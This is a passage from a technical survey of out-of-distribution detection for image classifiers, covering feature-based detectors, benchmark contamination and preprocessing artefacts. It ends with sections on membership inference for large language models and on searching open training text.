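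*Mahalanobis++* (2025) found this problem in real networks. The length of a feature vector can correlate strongly with its Mahalanobis score, and the ordinary detector missed foreign inputs with short vectors. Scaling every vector to unit length before computing the means and the covariance let the detector catch these inputs. It also brought the features closer to normal distributions with a shared covariance, which the method assumes. In the paper's experiments, the scaled version beat nearest neighbours in every case. Ghosal and colleagues also scaled the features for their Mahalanobis detector, but it did worse than nearest neighbours on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so which method does better evidently depends on the network and the data.

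Scaling feature vectors to unit length also discards information. In a ReLU network, the features, like the logits, eventually grow at a constant rate along a line leading away from the data. Their distance from the training features then usually grows too, and a detector that uses unscaled features will detect this. With scaling, the feature vector instead approaches a fixed direction, which may be close to that of a training class.

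A compromise is to scale only partly, by dividing the features by a power of their length. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, combine this with a measure of curvature. They first computed how sharply a loss based on the energy bends when the network's weights change. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the largest curvature was 203 on genuine images, 1,228 on near-OOD images and 3,417 on far-OOD ones. Curvature with respect to millions of weights takes too long to compute for every input, so their detector, FOLD, uses curvature with respect to the features. For two classes with shares p and 1 − p, the total curvature is

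p(1 − p) · ‖w₁ − w₂‖²,

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights that turn features into the two logits. If the squared distance between the weights is 4, the curvature is 0.04 for p = 0.99 and 0.96 for p = 0.6. The score is therefore closely related to the classifier's confidence, and without the scaling it would fall towards zero in the cases that Hein and colleagues describe. FOLD improved the average AUROC by 1.63 percentage points over earlier methods and the FPR95 by 2.30.

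### Directions outside the main ones

If a model has ten classes and a 2,048-dimensional feature space, its logits depend on at most ten directions in that space. An input can be highly abnormal in the other directions without any change to its predicted class or the model's confidence. *ViM* (2022), short for virtual-logit matching, adds information about this abnormality to the output.

The method first finds the principal subspace, which is spanned by the directions in which the training features vary most. It then removes the part of an input's feature vector that lies in this subspace, leaving the residual r, which should be short for an in-distribution input. The method multiplies the residual's length by a scale factor α and treats the result, α‖r‖, as the logit of an imaginary extra class. The score is that class's softmax probability. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution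 Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) gives α as the average largest logit of in-distribution inputs divided by their average residual length.

Suppose these averages are 10 and 2, so α is 5. Suppose also that two inputs both have logits of 10 and 2. The first has a residual of length 1, so its extra logit is 5 and the imaginary class gets a share of 0.7%. The second has a residual of length 3, so its extra logit is 15 and the share is 99.3%. Without the extra logit, the largest softmax share and the energy are the same for both inputs, so neither score can separate them.

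*In or Out?* (2023) follows the method's own recommendation of 1,000 "main" directions for networks with at least 2,048 features and 512 for networks with at least 768. If an input from outside the training distribution differs from the training data only along those directions, the difference does not affect the residual, and the detector has to rely on the logits.

### Whether concentration is to blame

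Ghosal and colleagues argue that distance concentration, which Beyer and colleagues described in 1999, limits all these detectors. They imagine 50,000 points spread evenly in a cube with sides of length 1 in 2,048 dimensions. A smaller cube that holds ten of them needs a share of 10/50,000 of the volume, so its side must be

0.0002^(1/2048) ≈ 0.9958.

The ten "nearest" points thus come from a region that spans almost the full width of the space in every coordinate.

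The arithmetic is right for points spread evenly in a cube, but a classifier's features are not spread that way. Training pulls images of the same class together, and the features vary mostly in a limited number of directions. The network in the main CIFAR experiments also had only 342 features. Even if points were evenly spread and their neighbours were distant, foreign inputs could still be detected as long as they were consistently farther away.

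Their remedy, Subspace Nearest Neighbor (SNN), changes how the classifier learns. A class's logit is normally computed by multiplying each feature by that class's weight for it and adding up the products. SNN adds up only the s largest products. If the products are 3, 2, 0.5 and −1 and s is 2, the logit is 5 instead of 4.5. The chosen features can differ between classes and between images, and the best results on CIFAR came from using a quarter of the features. After training, the detector measures nearest-neighbour distances as before. The table gives the FPR95 of several detectors, all for DenseNet-101 networks. The first and third columns of results are averages over six foreign image sets.

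| Detector | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax share | 52.1% | 64.7% | 77.6% |
| Energy | 28.4% | 50.6% | 57.1% |
| Mahalanobis, unit length | 44.6% | 87.7% | 56.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 18.5% | 58.3% | 47.2% |
| SNN | 15.0% | 50.1% | 31.3% |

SNN clearly improved the detector on CIFAR-100, and accuracy rose slightly, from 75.1% to 75.6%. But several results suggest that the number of dimensions wasn't the main problem. When Ghosal and colleagues trained with random subsets of features of the same size, the FPR95 was 42.2%, less than a third of the improvement, and the AUROC was 0.850, no better than the 0.853 of ordinary nearest neighbours. Subsets of the least relevant features raised the FPR95 to 64.0%. If having too many coordinates were the problem, any small subset should have helped about equally. SNN also still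 computes distances using the whole feature vector, so the training must have changed what the features contain. With ResNet-50, which has about six times as many features, the improvement was smaller, from 53.1% to 46.0%.

Ghosal and colleagues also offer a theorem. The distance to the k-th neighbour gives an estimate of density: if a ball of volume B around an input reaches its k-th neighbour among N examples, the estimate is (k − 1)/(N·B). Let Δ be the difference in average true density between high-density points, which stand for genuine inputs, and low-density points, which stand for OOD inputs. Let Δ̂ be the same difference in estimated density. For m features,

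Δ̂ ≥ Δ − O((k/N)^(1/m) + k^(−1/2)).

The proof adds and subtracts the estimates and uses a known bound on their average error. As m grows, (k/N)^(1/m) rises towards 1, so the guaranteed difference shrinks.

The theorem gives only a lower bound on the difference Δ̂, so Δ̂ may still be large when the bound falls to zero or below. Showing that detection fails in high dimensions would require an upper bound that falls as the dimension grows. The "OOD" points in the proof are also rare draws from the training distribution, not inputs from a different one. Nor can the formula explain the measured improvement, because with k = 20 and N = 50,000, the term that depends on dimension falls only from 0.98 for 342 features to 0.91 for a quarter of them. Bringing it below one half would mean using only about ten features, and Ghosal and colleagues found that using too few made detection worse.

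Galesso, Argus and Brox (2022) found similar evidence in street scenes. In *Far Away in the Deep Space*, they looked for unfamiliar objects, such as animals on a road, by scoring each small part of a picture separately. Each part's score was the average distance from its feature vector to the three nearest of 100,000 stored vectors from ordinary scenes. The distances did not collapse onto a single value, and they separated familiar from unfamiliar objects better than a score based on the logits.

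How well nearest neighbours detected unfamiliar areas depended far more on the type of network than on the number of features. Galesso and colleagues measured average precision, the share of flagged areas that really are unfamiliar, averaged over thresholds. On one set of road pictures, nearest neighbours scored 79.5% with a vision transformer, and the energy score reached 56.4%. With ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, the figures were 40.9% and 40.0%. Both networks had 384 features. When they were retrained with fewer, detection improved greatly for ConvNeXt but got worse for the transformer.

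They suspected that the difference was related to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that each compute a separate group of features. Dividing ConvNeXt's features into three independently computed groups improved its detection, even though the total stayed at 384. They conclude that the curse of dimensionality harms nearest-neighbour methods but isn't catastrophic. The ConvNeXt result supports the claim of some harm, but the same number of features helped one network and hurt the other, so the number alone can't be the cause.

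### Pulling features towards their classes

If the contents of the features matter more than their number, one can train the network to arrange them better. Several recent methods give each class one or more reference points in feature space, called prototypes, and pull the training images towards the prototypes of their own class. In *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined a method that uses six prototypes for each CIFAR-100 class and found 55 pairs of prototypes from different classes that nearly coincided, including some for leopards and tigers.

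The proposed method, APEX, chooses the number of prototypes for each class by a statistical criterion that rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. It also adjusts the Mahalanobis distance to favour classes whose prototypes are compact and well separated. On CIFAR-100 with far-OOD images, the average FPR95 fell from 33.4% to 30.1% with the new prototypes and to 29.3% with the adjusted distance. In the same comparison, the energy score had an average FPR95 of 70.7% and a nearest-neighbour variant 60.2%.

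The explanation for the last few points is less secure. When Peng and colleagues assigned the chosen numbers of prototypes to the wrong classes at random, the FPR95 was still 30.8%. The correct assignment lowered it by only 0.7 points and the adjusted distance by another 0.8, and each of these steps is smaller than the reported variation of about 1.3 points. On near-OOD images, APEX still accepted 63.3% of the foreign inputs. (Whether such gains survive better benchmarks is a separate question.)

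Pulling features towards known classes can also backfire. Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied detectors that move the features of a new input towards the nearest class before scoring them. Suppose a genuine input scores 0.70 and a foreign one 0.65. If the movement raises the first to 0.72 and the second to 0.78, both now look more genuine, but the order is wrong. Leaving ties aside, the change in AUROC is exactly

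P(a wrong pair becomes right) − P(a right pair becomes wrong),

where each pair consists of a random genuine and a random foreign input. A small change can reverse only pairs that were almost tied, so the average rise in the scores says little about the effect on detection. Wang and Xiao found one rule that improved the AUROC on held-out validation data and consistently lowered it on the benchmarks. They also prove that no fixed adjustment that changes the order of some inputs can be an improvement for every pair of genuine and foreign distributions.

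### Features that training discards

Dropping irrelevant features removes noise, but a feature that is irrelevant to the classes may be the only one that reveals a foreign input. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, illustrate this with a linear model. Each input is

x = y·a + s,

where y is the class, either 1 or −1, a is a fixed direction, and s is variation unrelated to the class. The model computes features z = Ax and predicts the class from them. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on large weights. Any part of A that responds to directions other than a increases the penalty without improving the predictions, so the best A ignores those directions. If a foreign input differs from a genuine one by a shift δ at right angles to a, then

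A(x + δ) − Ax = Aδ = 0,

and the two have identical features.

Suppose each input has two coordinates. The first is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and the second is a brightness that varies slightly around 0 in the training data. The trained model keeps the first coordinate and drops the second. The input (1, 0) is typical of the training data, while (1, 50) is far brighter than any training image. Both have the same feature, so no distance computed from the features can separate them.

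*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) uses the term "feature collapse" for a network mapping inputs from outside the training distribution to the same parts of feature space as inputs from inside it. Test accuracy doesn't reveal the collapse, because the features the network discards don't help with the task. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) shows this with two crescent-shaped classes in a plane, which networks with and without collapsed features classified equally well.

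Yang and colleagues expect the problem to be worst when all training images come from one domain, such as tissue under a microscope. In CIFAR-10, the background helps tell ships from deer, so training encourages the network to represent it. If every picture is a microscope slide, what the slides have in common doesn't help tell the classes apart. Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on eight single-domain data sets and measured the effective rank of the 2,048 features, which equals m if the variation is spread equally over m directions. On six of the data sets, the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes.

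They also prove a limit on what nearest neighbours can detect. Let ε measure how much genuine and foreign features differ within the main directions, and suppose that the squared length of the features' component outside those directions averages at most τ² for both groups. Then the scores of one group would have to move by at most ε + 4τ² on average to match those of the other.

Unlike the theorem of Ghosal and colleagues, this result limits the difference in scores between genuine and foreign inputs, but even a small difference can be enough to tell them apart. If all genuine scores lie between 0.001 and 0.002 and all foreign ones between 0.003 and 0.004, the average difference is only 0.002, yet the AUROC is 1. In 28 of 30 tests on the collapsed data sets, foreign inputs had longer parts outside the main directions, so the networks had not discarded all the information that distinguishes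 them.

Mahalanobis distance can exploit such small differences because it divides each deviation by the standard deviation of genuine features in that direction. If that standard deviation is 0.001, a foreign input that deviates by 0.01 is ten standard deviations away. Users often add a small constant to every variance to keep the covariance matrix invertible, and this can remove the advantage. With a constant of 0.01, the same deviation contributes only 0.1 to the distance instead of 10.

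The table shows results for six of the eight data sets. Yang and colleagues define FPR95 the other way round, as the share of genuine inputs that the detector rejects when it rejects 95% of foreign ones. The foreign images come from other domains.

| Training images | Effective rank divided by number of classes | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney tissue | about 1 | 3.7% | 31.5% | 79.2% |
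| Clothing | about 1 | 6.3% | 14.9% | 15.8% |
| Colon tissue | about 1 | 12.7% | 13.3% | 70.7% |
| Food | about 1 | 52.2% | 62.8% | 62.9% |
| Waste | 13 | 14.5% | 31.8% | 35.0% |
| Rocks | 62 | 46.5% | 60.4% | 70.6% |

Collapse alone does not explain these results. The Mahalanobis detector did far better on kidney tissue, whose features had collapsed, than on rocks, whose features had not. Part of the reason may be that the rock data set has only about 1,550 training images, too few to estimate a covariance matrix for 2,048 features. The energy score did badly on both kinds of tissue, which would make sense if the remaining evidence lies in directions that do not affect the logits.

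### Keeping the discarded directions

One way to prevent collapse is to require that the network never shrink distances too much. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* asks for two constants, K_L and K_U, such that for all inputs x₁ and x₂,

K_L · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ K_U · d(x₁, x₂).

The left half keeps different inputs apart in feature space, and the right half keeps similar inputs together. A map that preserves distances in this sense also preserves dimension, so a network with fewer features than pixels can't satisfy the left half for all images. At best, it can do so on a lower-dimensional surface, such as the data manifold, and foreign inputs may lie off that surface.

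The condition still helps in practice. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that it reduced collapse, mostly because of residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that information can bypass the layer. Another approach trains the network to reconstruct its input from the features, but some features irrelevant to the classes still collapsed. Preserving everything also had a drawback, since a network that had to represent colour did worse on coloured versions of the handwritten digits it had learned without colour.

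Yang and colleagues take the missing information from another network, DINOv2, which learned from a broad collection of unlabeled images. They strip its features of the directions that separate the classes, and train the classifier to predict what is left as well as the class. DINOv2 isn't needed after training. With the detectors set to catch 95% of images from other domains, the average share of genuine inputs rejected across the eight data sets fell from 25.6% to 13.9% for the Mahalanobis detector, and from 26.4% to 15.7% for ViM.

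The teacher's own features worked even better for images from other domains, with only 1.1% of genuine inputs rejected. But for new classes from the same domain, such as a type of tissue missing from the training set, the teacher alone rejected 81.2% of genuine inputs. The ordinary classifier with a Mahalanobis detector rejected 70.1%, and the classifier trained with the teacher's help rejected 59.1%.

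## Audits of the benchmarks and of what detectors respond to

As the DINOv2 results show, a detector's score depends heavily on the foreign images in the test, so it matters how researchers choose them.

### How researchers build a benchmark

Researchers build a benchmark by taking one labelled dataset as in-distribution and drawing the OOD inputs from other datasets. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) does this for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a smaller version of ImageNet, and compares about 40 methods. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show individual objects. The far-OOD images are digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The team removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 scenes that overlapped with CIFAR's classes. They also set aside 1,000 images from 20 other classes for choosing each detector's settings. Some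 earlier researchers had used the same OOD images for choosing settings and for testing, which makes results too optimistic.

ImageNet has so many classes that it is hard to judge which datasets resemble it. Zhang and colleagues therefore counted a dataset as near-OOD for ImageNet if detectors did badly on it, so near-OOD inputs are harder there partly by definition. For CIFAR-100 they grouped the datasets by content, and the maximum softmax probability detected near-OOD images slightly better (AUROC 0.803) than far-OOD ones (0.778).

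### Genuine objects among the foreign images

For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein looked through 400 random images from each of the datasets most often used as OOD tests for ImageNet classifiers. They counted the images that show an object from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

| Test dataset | Images that show an ImageNet class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
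| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the overlap is visible in the class names. Places has a class for hayfields, and ImageNet has one for hay. Other images contain an object from an ImageNet class by accident. One picture of a flying fox, a kind of bat, has oranges in the background, and ImageNet has a class for oranges. A strong network recognised the oranges with high confidence, which counts as an error. A weaker network classified the bat as a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was so low that the detector rejected the image, which counts as a success.

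Suppose a detector perfectly separates images with ImageNet objects from images without them, and gives contaminated test images the same range of scores as genuine ImageNet images. On Places, where 59.5% of the images are contaminated, it would still have an FPR95 of 57% (95% of 59.5%) and an AUROC of only 0.70. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images, detectors' FPR95 fell by more than half in some cases. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the supposed errors on Species contained an ImageNet object.

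OpenOOD still uses SSB-hard and Textures. By the same calculation, a perfect detector would score 0.79 on SSB-hard, though the true maximum may be higher because an object in the background is less typical of ImageNet than one in the centre.

All this assumes that an image is OOD if it contains no object from a known class. If OOD instead means that an image came from a different source than ImageNet, then every photograph in Places is OOD, even one that shows an ImageNet class such as hay. Benchmarks mix the two meanings, because they take images from a different source but label them by content.

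### Traces of image processing

Images from a different source can also carry traces unrelated to their content. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) made OOD tests for CIFAR by cropping or shrinking larger photographs to 32 by 32 pixels. The shrunken versions became very popular. *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) showed that a simple measure of an image's smoothness detects these shrunken images surprisingly well, and made new versions with a different resizing method.

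*Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) changed only the interpolation, the rule for computing a resized image's pixels from the original's, and the scores of several leading detectors varied widely. FPR95 was unusually low with nearest-neighbour interpolation, which copies single pixels and tends to leave jagged edges.

These traces can be distinctive. Shrinking an image, enlarging it again and subtracting the original leaves only the distortions from resizing. In *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026), networks trained on these distortions alone identified which web collection an image came from with 88% to 89% accuracy, compared with 84% to 87% on the ordinary images. A detector that uses such traces would be right about the source but useless for finding unfamiliar objects.

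In-distribution test images can also differ in distribution from the training images. Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023), in *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models*, compared the official training and test sets of house numbers using FID, which measures how much two sets of images differ. Two separate samples of 10,000 training images had an FID of 3.3, but a training sample and a test sample had an FID of 16.7. For CIFAR-10, both figures were 5.2. Mixing all the house-number images and splitting them again at random removed the difference between the two FIDs.

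Classifiers did about equally well with either division of SVHN into training and test images, which may be why nobody had noticed the mismatch. But generative models gave the official test images a higher likelihood than the training images, apparently because the test set has a larger share of easy images. A likelihood detector trained on SVHN therefore looks better than it should. The mismatch may also exaggerate the mistake that models trained on CIFAR-10 make when they give house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. It can't be the main cause, though, since models trained on clothing make the same mistake with handwritten digits.

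### Rankings that change with the test

The table gives some of the AUROCs from OpenOOD. ASH removes a large share of a late layer's activations before computing the score.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax share | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
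| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ViM | 0.887 | 0.935 | 0.721 | 0.927 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

No method was best in every test. ASH was the best of these six on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, nearest neighbours did better than the largest softmax probability on far-OOD images but worse on near-OOD ones. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) had already found such inconsistencies with three detectors on three small datasets in *No True State-of-the-Art?*.

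Zhang and colleagues also counted altered images of known classes, such as blurred photographs and drawings, as in-distribution. The near-OOD AUROC of most detectors on ImageNet then fell by more than 0.10. For the detector that uses the largest softmax share, it fell from 0.760 to 0.608. Many detectors evidently react to a change of style as well as to a new class.

How a network was trained also affects how well detectors work on it. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but by different methods. The type of OOD image accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC. The combination of network and detector accounted for another 21%, far more than either the network or the detector did alone. Several detectors did best, or nearly so, on the network with standard training, probably because researchers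 had developed them on such networks.

Even large comparisons of detectors can disagree. GRAM, a detector that looks for unusual patterns of activation in many layers, was among the strongest in the study by Krumpl and colleagues but among the weakest on ImageNet in OpenOOD. One possible reason is that the OOD tests in the study by Krumpl and colleagues included digits, clothing and synthetic images.

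### Unusual features, unsure networks and foreign inputs

Li and colleagues argue that better benchmarks would not solve the problem, because detectors built on a classifier don't measure whether an input came from another distribution. Feature-based detectors measure whether the input's features are unusual, and output-based detectors measure whether the network is unsure which label to choose.

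To show that OOD inputs need not have unusual features, Li and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and used dogs as OOD inputs. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Training had not required the network to learn how cats differ from dogs, so their features overlapped.

They also use this to explain why near-OOD inputs are harder to detect, since telling them apart from in-distribution inputs takes fine details that the network didn't need to learn. The results of *In or Out?* fit this explanation well. One of the best detectors accepted 98% of pictures of Galápagos fur seals, which ImageNet classifiers tend to mistake for sea lions. A similar network trained on about 21,000 classes, including fur seals, correctly identified 92% of them. The pictures therefore show the difference between the two animals, but a network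 trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes doesn't need to learn it.

Li and colleagues then estimated how much information the features contain by training a linear classifier on both genuine and foreign features. A real detector would not have the foreign features to train on. The foreign images came from ImageNet-OOD, which has 31,807 manually selected images from 637 classes, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). Even with the largest DINOv2 network, the classifier's AUROC was below 95%, where 100% is perfect.

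Their claim that this error is irreducible for any feature-based method is too strong. For example, a detector that measures distance from the centre of a thin shell can easily separate the centre from the shell itself, although a linear classifier can't.

A second experiment supports their case better and shows that the problem of irrelevant coordinates also occurs in real networks. When they used the foreign images to choose which 32 to 256 principal components to keep, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the components that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

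Output-based detectors have a different weakness. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a network's predictions for them are rightly uncertain. When Li and colleagues restricted the genuine inputs to such photographs, the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6. They also report that detectors can't distinguish genuine images from the "striped" class of Textures. This is weaker evidence, because Bitterwolf and colleagues found that images in that class often show zebras, an ImageNet class.

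Common remedies have limits as well:

- Some methods train several networks and measure how much they disagree. With more training data the networks agree more, including on foreign inputs, so this signal fades as the data grow.
- Adding a class for "anything else" requires examples of it. In one test, a network with cups and skyscrapers in this class recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters or mice. Its known classes were keyboards and porcupines.
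- Training a network to be unsure about a set of outliers improved detection on most tests, but lowered its accuracy on altered images of known classes by over 10%.

One reply is that a user who wants to catch wrong predictions may not care where an input came from, since low confidence is a useful warning even when the input is genuine. Measurements by Krumpl and colleagues support this. The largest softmax probability separated correctly classified genuine images from misclassified ones with an AUROC of 0.848, compared with 0.632 for nearest neighbours and 0.500 for GRAM. GRAM separated OOD images equally well from both groups, so it comes closer to what Li and colleagues want, but it gives no warning of mistakes on genuine images. Unusual features can also be worth knowing about in themselves, for instance to decide which inputs a person should look at first.

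The reply doesn't cover a network that confidently labels a dog as a truck, an error that may not show in either the output or the features. But Zhang and Wischik's formula shows that nobody can compute the probability Li and colleagues want without assumptions about the foreign inputs. Every detector therefore relies on some substitute for that probability, and whether the substitute is good depends on the use.

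### Ink marks and the invisible gorilla

In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found an exception to what researchers often assume, that an input becomes easier to detect as it looks less like the training data. The name comes from an experiment in which many people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

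One study trained networks to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones, using photographs without ink marks or colour charts, and then tested whether detectors would flag photographs that contained either. It classed marks as similar to the lesions if their colour was close to that of an average lesion, such as red, and as dissimilar if they were colours such as black, green or purple. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink.

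The study covered 40 detectors and seven benchmarks. On the real skin photographs, the AUROC of feature-based detectors averaged 7.1 percentage points lower for dissimilar colours than for similar ones. For detectors that use the output or the layer before it, the difference was 1.5 points. On pictures of metal nuts, the nearest-neighbour AUROC fell from 0.71 to 0.37, but that test had only 16 images with ink.

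Photographs with red marks might differ from the rest in some other way, so Anthony and colleagues also recoloured the charts. They turned the similar ones black and gave the dissimilar ones the colour of an average lesion. Nearly all detectors still did better on the lesion-coloured charts.

In another experiment, they added small squares to chest X-rays and used a network trained to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear bright. The Mahalanobis AUROC was 6.3 points lower for the darkest squares than for the brightest. When they darkened the hearts in the training images and retrained the network, the AUROC was 4.3 points lower for the brightest squares than for the darkest. The range of squares was the same both times, so this is good evidence that detection depends on what the network has learned to look for.

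A likely explanation is that colour differences lie mostly along directions in which the training features already vary a lot, and Mahalanobis distance gives those directions little weight. Anthony and colleagues used colour charts to identify the five directions most sensitive to colour. Removing these directions narrowed the gap for several detectors, even though the test used ink rather than colour charts. Randomly changing colours during training had mixed effects, and strong changes lowered accuracy by 5.5 points.

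The missed marks were not harmless. Purple ink lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 20 points and black ink by about 9.

### What a score says about an unseen kind of input

If a detector accepts 20% of 10,000 OOD images, that rate has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. This precision applies to new images of the same kinds, processed in the same way and given to the same network. How well the rate predicts results on a new kind of input depends more on the number of kinds tested than on the number of images.

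With this in mind, Bitterwolf and colleagues made NINCO, a test set of 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked each image for ImageNet objects. If a new kind of input were a random draw from the same pool as these classes, it would have at most a 1 in 65 chance of being harder than all of them. But this guarantees almost nothing, because 98% of the images in the hardest class, fur seals, were accepted. The classes also weren't a random draw, since Bitterwolf and colleagues chose them, and they point out that nobody can sample at random from everything a model might encounter.

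A detector can score well on difficult images and still fail on easy ones. With ConvNeXt, the Mahalanobis detector was among the better ones on NINCO, yet it accepted every plain black, white or grey image. A broken or covered camera could produce such images.

A benchmark score is therefore evidence about an untested kind of input only to the extent that we have reason to think that input resembles the tested kinds in the features the network and detector use. Failures are easier to interpret, because a detector that accepts black images in a test will also accept them in use, however well it scores on other inputs. Users can learn more from testing the kinds of foreign input they expect, with their own cameras, image processing and network, than from an average over someone else's datasets.

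## Studies of large language models and their training text

A picture of a fur seal can fall outside an image classifier's fixed list of classes, but a large language model has no such list. It predicts the next token of any text and has learned from trillions of tokens on almost every subject. Most developers keep their training text secret, so outsiders can't measure how far an input lies from the nearest training example.

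Even when the training text is available, it is hard to say which inputs count as new. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 strings of 20 tokens, and a training set of a few trillion tokens contains at most a few trillion of them. Most of the other strings are gibberish, but a great many are ordinary sentences. For example, a message asking a dentist to move an appointment because the patient's parrot has escaped is probably new word for word, even though it is an ordinary message.

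It helps to ask separately whether a text was in the training set, whether it resembles the training set, and whether a task needs something a model can't learn from the training set. The request "prove the Riemann hypothesis" must occur many times in the training text of any large model, but until November 2026 no proof existed for a model to learn from.

### Guessing membership from likelihood

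A membership inference attack is a test that guesses from a model's outputs whether a text was in its training set. The simplest attack uses perplexity, which for a text of N tokens is

exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)).

If a model gives four tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2, their product is 1/128 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 128, about 3.4. Training raises the probability of the training text, so a low perplexity suggests that a text was in the training data. But simple or repetitive text has a low perplexity even if the model wasn't trained on it. An attack called Zlib therefore adjusts for how well the text compresses, much as Serrà and colleagues did with images.

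In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text is public. They took members and non-members from the same sources and matched them in word frequencies and, where possible, in date and quality. They discarded any non-member with 20% or more of its 13-token sequences in the training text. As a check, they trained a classifier on the words alone, without access to the model, and it scored within 0.02 of chance on every kind of text.

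The best attacks, including Zlib, distinguished members from non-members with an average AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.65 for plain perplexity. The 15 attacks that need no labelled examples averaged 0.58. This average was only slightly higher for the largest model, with 32 billion parameters (0.61), than for the smallest, with one billion (0.56).

School maths problems from the GSM8K data set were an exception. The eight most effective attacks had an average AUROC of 0.88 on them, compared with 0.50 on academic papers, and Zlib reached 0.99 with the largest model. The members and non-members in this test are the same kind of problem, so both are in-distribution. However, with an AUROC of 0.99 and roughly normal scores, a threshold that accepts 95% of the training problems would wrongly reject about 95% of new ones. This is an extreme case, but it shows why thresholds should be set using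 held-out examples.

Earlier benchmarks often gave higher scores because their members and non-members differed in other ways. WikiMIA, for example, takes its members from Wikipedia text written before 2017 and its non-members from text written after 2023. A program could do well on it by looking for recent years in the text, without access to the model. When Shi and colleagues stopped matching members to non-members, the AUROC of perplexity on web pages about maths rose by 0.29 and the AUROC of Zlib fell by 0.31. The largest change for any attack was 0.42. Differences in date or style can therefore make an attack look much better or much worse than it is.

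*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) offers two explanations for the attacks' weak results. Models often train on each text only once, so it may leave little trace, and texts outside the training set share many phrases with texts in it. Better attacks might overcome the first problem, but the second makes it unclear what should count as part of the training set. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) adds the case of a lightly reworded training text, which no longer matches the original string but may still contain the same sensitive information.

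*Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership tests can still work on large language models when they combine evidence from many documents. Weak evidence accumulates, as in other batch tests. If scores are normal and independent, averaging them over 100 documents raises an AUROC of 0.58 to about 0.98. But averaging amplifies a small difference in style just as much, so collections of documents need even more careful matching than single documents.

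### Searching open training text

When a model's training text is public, researchers can search it directly. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that highlights the parts of an OLMo model's answer that occur word for word in its training data of 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

The tool relies on a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there. For the text "the cat saw the dog", the sorted list is:

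- cat saw the dog
- dog
- saw the dog
- the cat saw the dog
- the dog

To look up "the cat slept", the tool finds where the phrase would fall in this list, between the last two entries. The longest match must be with one of these two neighbours, and here it is "the cat". Each comparison halves the part of the list left to search, so about 42 comparisons are enough for 4.6 trillion positions.

The tool repeats this from every position in the answer and drops matches that lie inside longer ones. It then keeps matches that are long or contain rare words, and ranks the documents they come from by relevance. The search took about 4.5 seconds for answers averaging 458 tokens.

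In one example, an OLMo model correctly solved a problem from a mathematics competition. The tool found one line of the solution word for word in the training data, a calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. This shows that the model could have learned the line from its training data, but not that it had seen the whole problem or that this document caused the answer. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause. Methods that estimate the influence of individual training examples take too much computation to use on trillions of tokens.

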